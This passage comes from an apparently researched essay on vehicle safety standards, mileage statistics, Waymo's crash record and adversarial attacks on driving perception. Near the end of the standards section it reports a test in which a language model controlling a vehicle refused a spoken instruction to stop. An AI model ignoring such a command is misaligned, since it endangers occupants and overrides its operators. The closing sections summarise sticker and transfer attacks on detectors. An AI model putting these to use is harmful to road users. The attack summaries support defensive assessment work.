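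Mohseni and colleagues cite a 2017 assessment by Salay and others that found that about 40 percent of the standard's software methods do not apply to machine learning. The remaining methods are still useful, particularly for the ordinary code around the network, and the hourly hardware target still applies to the chip that runs the network. Mohseni and colleagues also suggest splitting a large network into smaller ones with narrower tasks, which are easier to specify. Developers of end-to-end systems have instead combined tasks in one large network.

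Even a perfect specification of the detector would leave a gap, because ISO 26262 takes the vehicle's intended behaviour as given. ISO states in its summary of the hardware part that it does not address nominal performance, meaning how well the system works without faults. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down beside a queue of vehicles, a car that passes the queue at 30 mph and cannot stop for a child has not malfunctioned.

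### ISO 21448 and the scenes nobody has listed

ISO 21448 covers this gap, including the detector that runs as designed and still misses the pedestrian. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe how it sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the missed pedestrian, these might contain:

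| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult uses a marked crossing in daylight, and the car stops in every test. | A child steps out between queuing cars, and the detector registers her too late. |
| Unknown | A man crosses on stilts. Nobody has tested this, but the car would stop. | Two people carry a sheet of plasterboard across the road. Nobody has tested this, and the car would not stop. |

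Developers have to shrink both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They begin by looking for triggering conditions. To handle the child between the cars, they can make the vehicle slow down beside queues, add such scenes to the training data, or remove school streets from the operational design domain at drop-off time. Developers must show through tests that these measures work in the known scenes. They search for unknown ones with simulations, randomised scenes and driving on real roads.

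Hodge and colleagues automate part of the search for hazards. One language model generates scenes from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second critiques them, and a simulator runs the resulting scenes. The first model then varies the scenes that caused trouble or generates new ones. They report that this method found more hazards than the methods they compared it with. However, such a search cannot show how many unsafe scenes it missed, and a simulator contains only the objects and behaviour that its makers put in.

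A learned component makes both areas harder to manage. Engineers cannot read its triggering conditions off the weights and have to find most of them by trial. Retraining can also move scenes back. A network that has learned to detect half-hidden children may now miss some adults at crossings, and the developers will not know until they repeat those tests. (A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, deals with attackers.)

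ISO 21448 requires developers to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if the hazard has no ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a driver assistance feature that wrongly offers hands-off driving on an unsuitable road. They rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM (no ASIL) under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 still requires the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

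The standard allows a choice of acceptance criteria. One is positive risk balance. A similar one, GAMAB (from its French initials), requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A third is to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A fourth, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk of death with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

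Developers then have to turn the chosen criterion into a number they can test. Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 3 × 10⁻⁵ events per hour, or 3,000 times the hardware target for ASIL D. Their figure illustrates a method for a supervised feature and should not be used as a limit for robotaxis, but it shows how much higher a failure rate a developer might accept from perception than from hardware.

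For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking such a vehicle-level target down into performance requirements for each component. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this. The difficulty is clear with the pedestrian detector, whose developers normally measure errors per image.

### From missed frames to missed pedestrians

Failing to detect a pedestrian in a single frame rarely does harm, because tracking software retains the pedestrian's last position. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a system that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and crashes into it after five more.

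Suppose the robotaxi's detector processes ten frames a second and misses pedestrians in 1 percent of them. Ten misses in a row would leave the car unable to detect a pedestrian for one second, during which it travels 13 metres at 30 mph. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in ten given frames would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Suppose also that 30 pedestrians an hour cross the car's path and that each is in view for 20 frames. The car would then have about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of these one-second gaps per hour, three billion times fewer than the ASIL D hardware target allows.

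But the errors are not independent. A woman in a dark coat in front of a dark wall looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so the same weights will give her almost the same score. In the extreme case, the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame where that pedestrian appears, and never misses the others. Its frame error rate is still 1 percent, but it overlooks 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 pedestrians an hour, or about one every three hours.

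The two middle rows below show cases where a miss makes another miss in the next frame more likely, while the overall miss rate stays at 1 percent.

| Chance that one miss follows another | Chance of missing ten given frames | One-second gaps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0035 |
| 80% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.12 |
| 100% (same pedestrian missed throughout) | 10⁻² | 0.3 |

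The hourly figure grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷ from the first row to the last. Comparing a frame error rate with an hourly hardware target therefore requires a model of how the errors are correlated.

Whether errors are correlated from frame to frame also depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) treats errors in locating an oncoming car as independent when rain causes them, but as dependent when the car's reflective surface does, because the surface is the same in every frame. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not prevent more collisions. The length of the gaps between detections mattered far more. A requirement on the average error rate could lead developers to remove isolated misses, which are mostly harmless,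 and leave the long gaps. A limit on the length of gaps in each condition would be more useful.

To estimate how often gaps lead to collisions, engineers also need to know how often a gap coincides with danger. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) derives a tolerable rate of perception errors on motorways from a tolerable failure rate for the vehicle, using the share of driving at each speed and the probability of a dangerous situation at that speed. It assumes that speed does not affect how often the system misses an object, but acknowledges that this may not hold entirely in practice. Splitting the requirement across redundant sensors can lower the demands on each, but the calculation then depends on how often the sensors fail together.

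### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle functions that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so work on the pedestrian detector begins once engineers have assigned the detector a safety requirement.

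They first refine this requirement by describing the inputs that the detector must handle, such as distances, lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden, and by setting limits on its errors. They also consider general properties that affect safety. Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness among these. Robustness might become a requirement that detection hardly worsens in light rain, and fairness a requirement that it works as well for children as for adults.

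Abbaspour and colleagues turned hazards into requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. They required at least 99 percent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software must also compute its confidence at least five times a second. At that minimum rate, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, the first requirement permits 1,800 errors and the second permits one. The two are compatible only if the second counts a long run of errors as a single event. The researchers present their list as a proof of concept, but it shows how easily requirements per image and per hour can conflict.

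The datasets have their own lifecycle of requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to requirements on the data, and back. For the half-hidden child, developers might require a certain number of recordings of children emerging from between vehicles, labelled from the first moment any part of the child is visible. This is the standard's most direct answer to the specification problem. If the data is the specification, engineers can at least review it as carefully as a written one. They can check that the recordings cover every category on their list, but they cannot be sure that the list is complete or that the network has learned what they meant.

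Developers then test the component and analyse its safety, and may revise the data, the design or the requirement based on the results. An annex compares machine learning with ISO 26262 and identifies where the older methods need changing. The August 2024 draft from ISO also has annex headings on robust learning and on data unlike the training set. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the detector. If it retrains the network, it must validate and approve the new version before putting it on the road. This addresses the problem of retraining, although repeating the tests can be expensive.

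This work supports an assurance argument, which becomes part of the safety case. The top claim might be that the detector's remaining errors do not create unreasonable risk. To support it, the developers would argue that they have described the possible inputs well enough, that the data represents those inputs, that the test results meet the limits, and that monitoring will reveal mistakes in the first three points. The argument may combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. An assessor can accept the test results and still reject the top claim, for instance because all the recordings of children come from one sunny city.

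ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for designing, verifying and validating ADSs, connects this work to the whole vehicle. Engineers can use it for the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. According to ISO, its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It therefore gives the pedestrian detector's developers more specific guidance than ISO/PAS 8800 alone, which covers AI in any vehicle function, even engine control. A separate standard, UL 4600, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain.

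### A trial on a battery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. An inaccurate estimate can lead to overcharging, and in the worst case the battery overheats and releases gas into the cabin.

The researchers used a "safety cage" as the boundary between the two standards: a simple monitor without AI that checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. They assigned the monitor to ISO 26262 and its conventional tests. The network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, which has requirements on data quality, robustness and monitoring in use.

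They then tested the network's robustness by forcing single bits in its voltage, current or temperature readings to stay at 0 or 1. Some of these faults changed the estimates greatly. Voltage faults had the largest effect and temperature faults the smallest, even though forcing bits to 0 had distorted the temperature data the most. The size of an input error was therefore a poor guide to the size of the output error. The effect also varied with the state of the battery, and one voltage fault distorted the estimates mostly when the charge was below about 44 percent.

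This small trial used one existing research network and recordings of batteries discharging at room temperature, and the researchers left evaluating the monitor for later. It does show that an assessor can divide the work sensibly between the standards. The division will be harder to copy for the pedestrian detector, because voltage and temperature give a battery monitor a simple, independent sign of danger, but no equally simple measurement reveals that the camera has overlooked a child.

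### Whether the new standard closes the gap

Several researchers think ISO/PAS 8800 supplies what earlier standards lacked. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 no longer sufficient for AI and presents ISO/PAS 8800 as filling the gap. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes a runtime monitor, says the document directly addresses the unpredictable behaviour of learned components on unfamiliar inputs. The process now covers data, retraining and monitoring, so developers can no longer justify ignoring them by pointing to their absence from the standards.

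Hodge and colleagues object that the ISO document specifies what developers must achieve, but not how to verify, quantify and trace it in practice. Its introduction acknowledges that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible", because AI has so many applications and changes so fast. ISO adds that the document does not focus on the details of any specific method, such as deep neural networks.

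Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used the two older standards to break the vehicle's risk target down into error rates for the AI component. In their view, those standards do not explain how to do this for Level 3 and above. Engineers therefore start the ISO/PAS 8800 process without the number they most need for the pedestrian detector, its allowable error rate.

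Another problem is that developers who buy a large model may have no access to its training data. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose language models in an open-source system that turns spoken commands into vehicle controls. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. They ran the tests to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are on the road. They conclude that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are currently incomplete for such models.

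Both sides are partly right, since a standard can cover a subject without explaining how to master it. Prescribing methods too early also has risks. Code coverage was a sensible requirement for hand-written software, but developers could meet it for a neural network while learning almost nothing about the network. Without prescribed methods, however, two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same detector.

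BMW's Level 3 system shows that a manufacturer can fill the gap itself. Werling and colleagues describe how the company identified hazardous scenarios, measured the uncertainties of individual components and combined these uncertainties in simulations to estimate the risk of the whole vehicle. The system's regulatory approval relied on this framework. However, the system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare. The maker of a city robotaxi would have to measure how often its detector misses people, and for how long, in every kind of light and behind every kind of obstacle its cars may meet.

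## Calculating how much driving would prove safety

The most direct way to measure the safety of an ADS is to let it drive and count the crashes. The count reflects the whole system, from the pedestrian detector through the planner to the brakes, so nobody needs to set a separate allowable error rate for the detector. This works well for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that measuring the death rate takes an enormous amount of driving.

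### What a clean record shows

Suppose an ADS has the same small probability *p* of killing someone in each mile, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If *p* equals 3/*n*, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and at any higher death rate it is smaller. After *n* miles without a death, statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

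NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but a full year is the better benchmark because driving conditions change with the seasons. An ADS would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) = 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the 2025 average.

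A safe system can easily fail this test. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. An ADS with a fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6, and would have only a 55 percent chance of completing the distance without a death. An ADS 20 percent safer than humans would pass 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for one that is no safer.

At an average of 25 mph, the 2025 rate comes to 2.75 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death every 3.6 million hours. The ISO 26262 target for hardware at the strictest integrity level, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, is 27 times lower. Aviation regulators expect failures that would bring down an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is 275 times lower than the driving death rate. The comparison is rough because the hardware target counts failures that violate a safety goal, whether or not anyone dies,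 but matching the average driver is still a modest goal by the standards of safety engineering.

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate the stricter targets. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA added that writing several versions of the software does not avoid the problem, because the calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and that assumption is just as hard to test. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing should give it roughly an even chance of lasting the same time again.

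Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the argument to self-driving vehicles. They argue that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes road testing more important where the evidence it provides is weakest.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known calculation for self-driving vehicles comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its benchmarks are the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

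| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

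The second row is so much higher than the first because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The distance in the third row depends heavily on how much safer the system is than human drivers. If its death rate were only 5 percent lower than theirs, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

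Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts their conclusion but asks why the fleet should be so small. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

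Fleets are now larger than the RAND calculation assumed. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, based on the company's latest total and the December 2025 total given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would still take 44 years. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars would already be on sale or carrying passengers, but the RAND calculation is about proving safety before release.

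The calculation is lenient in treating the human death rate as exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could have continued to fall, although in 2025 it was almost exactly the same as in 2013. The benchmark also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used New York's taxi drivers, who had seven crashes with a death or critical injury in 2015 over an estimated 941 million miles. To show that it matched them, an ADS would need to drive 401 million miles with no such crash.

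### Counting what the assessor already knows

These calculations leave out what the assessor already knows before the car's first mile from simulations, track tests and an analysis of the emergency braking. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible death rate before the test, then updates these probabilities according to how well each rate predicts the results. This gives the probability that the system is acceptable. The 95 percent in the 3/*n* rule means instead that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 percent of the time.

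Nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible death rate, and when the data contain few or no deaths, an arbitrary choice of these starting probabilities can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only a partial statement of belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets an engineering goal of a hundredth of the human death rate. Among all the sets of probabilities that fit this statement, their method selects the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

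If nobody has died, the least favourable case has just two possibilities. With probability θ, the death rate is exactly at the goal ε, and otherwise it is just above the acceptable limit *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the system is acceptable is then

θe^(−ε*n*) ÷ [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)].

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (*p* − ε). The distances below use RAND's human rate as the limit and a hundredth of that rate as the goal.

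| Confidence before the test (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles thus applies to an assessor who starts out undecided. A sceptic needs more driving, and somebody who is already 95 percent sure needs none, so the initial confidence has to be based on good evidence. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how similar systems that passed similar checks performed in use, on simulation, and above all on simple safety subsystems. A program that only has to stop the car may not need machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The maker of a single undivided network has less of this evidence.

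One death can greatly increase the mileage required. The least favourable case then becomes one in which any system that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the system does not meet it. If the lowest achievable rate is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the researchers' illustrative figure, the assessor who started at 90 percent needs about 1.6 billion miles with only that one death, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. The Bayesian method requires fewer miles than RAND's after a test without deaths, but can require far more after a fatal crash.

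### Updates and the miles before them

All these formulas assume a constant death rate, but developers keep retraining learned systems. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the company's early 2026 pace. A month without a death would only show that the version's rate was below 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the US average.

Miles driven by the old version provide some evidence about the new version's safety if the two are similar in the ways that affect safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the vehicle's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes, if an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most of the accidents that the learned part would cause. They call this a first approximation, since retraining also changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. For a larger update or a move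 to another country, they have the assessor state how the new failure rate is likely to relate to the old one and base the calculation on that.

Companies can also limit how many people are at risk while they have little evidence of safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal to deploy in stages, in which each period of safe operation justifies a prediction about the next. Miles driven on earlier software still can't fully replace new ones, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every software version.

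The quality of the records matters as well as the distance driven. Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor, a separate component that can override the driving system. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If a log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not which kind they were, an assessor who tries to be cautious may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Classifying the failures takes work, because when a monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to determine whether there would have been a crash without the braking.

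### Waymo's record

Waymo's Safety Impact page provides the strongest fleet evidence so far. Through June 2026, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports NHTSA requires from every ADS operator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive.

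The comparison counts crashed vehicles per mile for both Waymo and human drivers. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. The figures include every crash of the given severity in which the Waymo car made contact with something, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
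|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals from those counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rate is known exactly. Waymo plots its own intervals, which allow for uncertainty in both its rate and the human rate, but the human benchmark covers so many miles that this makes little difference.

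The differences in injuries and airbag deployments are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Injury crashes at junctions had the largest reduction, with 15 compared to an expected 404. There were 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared to an expected 93. Front-to-rear crashes had a smaller reduction, with 88 compared to an expected 169, and make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. Kusano and others found a similar overall reduction in injury crashes, 80 percent, in earlier research that Waymo published at 7.1 million miles.

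Serious-injury data for a single city can still be misleading. Atlanta's data show a 100 percent reduction, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and they would have none about 15 percent of the time.

There is not enough data to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even if no one had died in a crash involving its cars, 271.3 million miles would only show that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the US average. That average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a system could in principle prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause a few unusually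 deadly ones.

### Evidence from outside Waymo

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Using claims avoids differences in how people report crashes to the police, but the study is only partly independent because Waymo took part. Anyone can check Waymo's crash comparison more directly, since Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmark data and the federal report number of each crash.

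Much less is known about other operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files ADS crash reports with NHTSA, but it has no mileage data. It can therefore compare the mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers, but it cannot show how often a company's vehicles crash. In a statement on Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says he hopes other companies will publish the same information.

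Waymo's results do not transfer to other self-driving systems. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. An assessor who treated self-driving cars as one category would average over systems whose crash rates differ by several orders of magnitude.

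### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. To account for the old cars, Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from recent model years and found reductions of 86 and 90 percent. Excluding drunk and distracted drivers is harder, because no one records how many miles they drive. Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver before release, but has no crash rate for such drivers. The reductions therefore show that Waymo's cars are safer than current traffic, but not whether they meet the legal standard of a competent and careful driver.

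Professional drivers would make a harder benchmark. About three serious crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million miles, while figures from Koopman and Wagner give one per 134 million for New York's taxis. These rates are not properly comparable, because New York's "critical" injuries are probably a narrower category than the incapacitating injuries in Waymo's data. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis or ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a narrower comparison by Chen and Shladover (2024) of Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

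Human drivers also leave an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows the same 82 percent reduction, so the correction does not explain the result.

Another objection is that the roads are easy. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo has a good reply about the comparison itself, because the human drivers in the benchmark use the same areas, and dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quieter ones. The match is imperfect, though. For example, the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison is also no evidence about roads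 outside the data, such as snowy roads or freeways, because none of the five areas has much snow and freeways are left out.

Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo regards this as part of the service's design and cites an independent audit of the programme. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, since the staff will be there too. Someone assessing the learned controller has to be more careful, because the mileage reflects the network together with its remote staff, its written limits and the company's decisions about where to operate. All three of these additions could improve a weak network's safety record.

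Some of the miles are also driven with nobody in the car, so a crash can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

The objection that averages hide rare events cannot be answered this way. A fleet can have 82 percent fewer injury crashes and still repeatedly mishandle a particular scene, such as a school bus with its stop arms out. Waymo does not use the comparison to decide whether new software is safe enough. It says it judges each release through a separate safety case, and that it pools the releases in the comparison because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics.

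### When simulated miles count

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need evidence besides test driving, including simulation and scenario tests. Both reduce the miles needed by skipping uneventful driving. Suppose a child steps out from between queuing cars once in every 10,000 miles of city driving. A developer simulates 10,000 such scenes, and the car hits the child in four of them. The estimated rate of these collisions is 4/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The car would have to drive 100 million miles on the road to encounter as many of these scenes.

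The estimate depends on three things that the simulator cannot establish by itself. First, the simulated child must look and move enough like a real one to the car's sensors, which the developer has to check by staging some of the same scenes on a track and comparing how the car responds. If simulated children are ten times easier to detect than real ones, a million more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error. Second, the mix of gaps, speeds and lighting in the scenes must match real traffic, or the developer must know how far it differs and correct for it. Third, the frequency of one in 10,000 miles must come from road data.

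Simulation must also run the software version that will go on the road. Even then, adding up the simulated scenes gives a rate only for known hazards. Some of the work that Salako and Muhammad review calls for firmer statistical rules on when to stop such testing, how to estimate the remaining risk and how to justify claims about the simulator's accuracy.

Scenario tests can show that a system is unsafe even when the simulator is too crude to show that it is safe. If a simulated car drives into a child, the developer can repeat the scene on a track and learn from it without knowing how common it is. Liu and colleagues found several unsafe scenarios for Autoware that they had not known about. Koopman and Wagner fed invalid data to autonomous vehicles' software, such as corrupted lidar readings and clocks running backwards, and report that this commonly exposed defects that extensive field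 testing had missed.

### Miles without attackers

The 3/*n* rule, the RAND table and Waymo's comparison all assume that future driving will resemble past driving. An attacker deliberately creates conditions unlike those in past driving, so ordinary mileage can show how rarely cars have been attacked, but not how often an attack succeeds.

Suppose Waymo's fleet has never encountered a sticker designed to hide a pedestrian from its detector. By the 3/*n* rule, its 271 million miles imply that such stickers have appeared less than once per 90 million miles. The detector could still fail every time it encounters one, and attackers could make the stickers more common at any time. If someone publishes a pattern that works, many cars may encounter it on the same day, and the resulting crashes would violate the formulas' assumption that crashes are independent.

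Prior evidence cannot fill this gap unless some of it comes from attacks. To use Zhao and colleagues' method for a changed environment, the assessor must justify a claim about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. If the new environment is hostile, the assessor can justify that claim only by having someone attack the system and recording how often it fails.

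## Finding out which attacks work on a driving system

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put printed stickers on a stop sign and filmed it outdoors from up to 30 feet away. An object detector missed the sign in about 64 percent of the video frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report this figure in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* and got 61 percent when they repeated the attack. Although the detector was not connected to a vehicle's brakes, the stickered stop sign became the standard example of an attack on a self-driving car.

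An assessor needs to know whether an attack makes the vehicle run a stop sign, hit somebody or stop where it shouldn't. An attack that fools the detector may not do any of these, because a tracker, a map, other sensors or a planner can correct the error before it affects the brakes. The same error can also have different outcomes. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists a misread traffic light as a cause of both running a red light and making an emergency stop that leaves the vehicle frozen in the road.

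Attackers can alter objects and markings in the scene, aim light or other signals at the sensors, write text for a driving model to read, or behave in traffic in ways the software handles badly.

### Patterns on signs and clothing

Attackers who use a printed pattern cannot set each pixel of the camera image, because distance, angle and light change how the print looks. They therefore compute a pattern that lowers the detector's score on average over many views of the object. This is easiest with a copy of the network, but attackers usually don't have one for a commercial car. Instead, they design the pattern against a public detector and hope the car's network makes similar mistakes. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

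In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. Altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car in real driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars, all recent models from best-selling brands in the US. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They used three published methods for hiding signs, each in two versions, on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and tested 30 combinations of attack, car and sign three times each.

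In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the papers that introduced the methods had reported an average of 52 percent for transfer between academic detectors.

With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would still fail every time in one case out of eight. The tests also counted an attack as successful if the sign was missing from the car's display, so they do not show what the brakes would have done. The cars had driver assistance and were not robotaxis. Still, one of the two successful methods had a transfer rate of only 19 percent in its original paper, yet it worked every time on a commercially available car. An attack's success rate on academic detectors is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular commercial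 car, and can be too high or too low.

### One altered sign on its way to the brakes

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a junction at 30 mph and someone has put stickers on the stop sign. The car needs about 15 metres to stop. If the planner has registered the sign before the car is that close to the line, the car can still stop in time, even if the stickers hide the sign over the last few metres, as long as the sign's location stays stored.

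Tracking software provides that memory. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried several settings, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving software that starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. At ten frames a second the car moves 1.3 metres per frame, so the sign would have to go undetected for 8 metres before the software deleted its track. Another setting deletes the track after 40 misses, or 54 metres. A pattern that works only at close range therefore starts working too late to get the track deleted. The review *SoK* (2022) found in simulation that two well-known attacks never made the car run the stop sign, and that a third succeeded at 10 mph but at none of the speeds from 15 to 30 mph, because the software still held the track it had started from further away.

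In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues measured how altered stop signs affected both the detector and the whole driving system. They filmed the signs from 4 to 45 metres away, recorded how often each detector found them at each distance, and fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The most successful attack fooled its detector 71 percent of the time, but none of the five made the simulated car run a stop sign.

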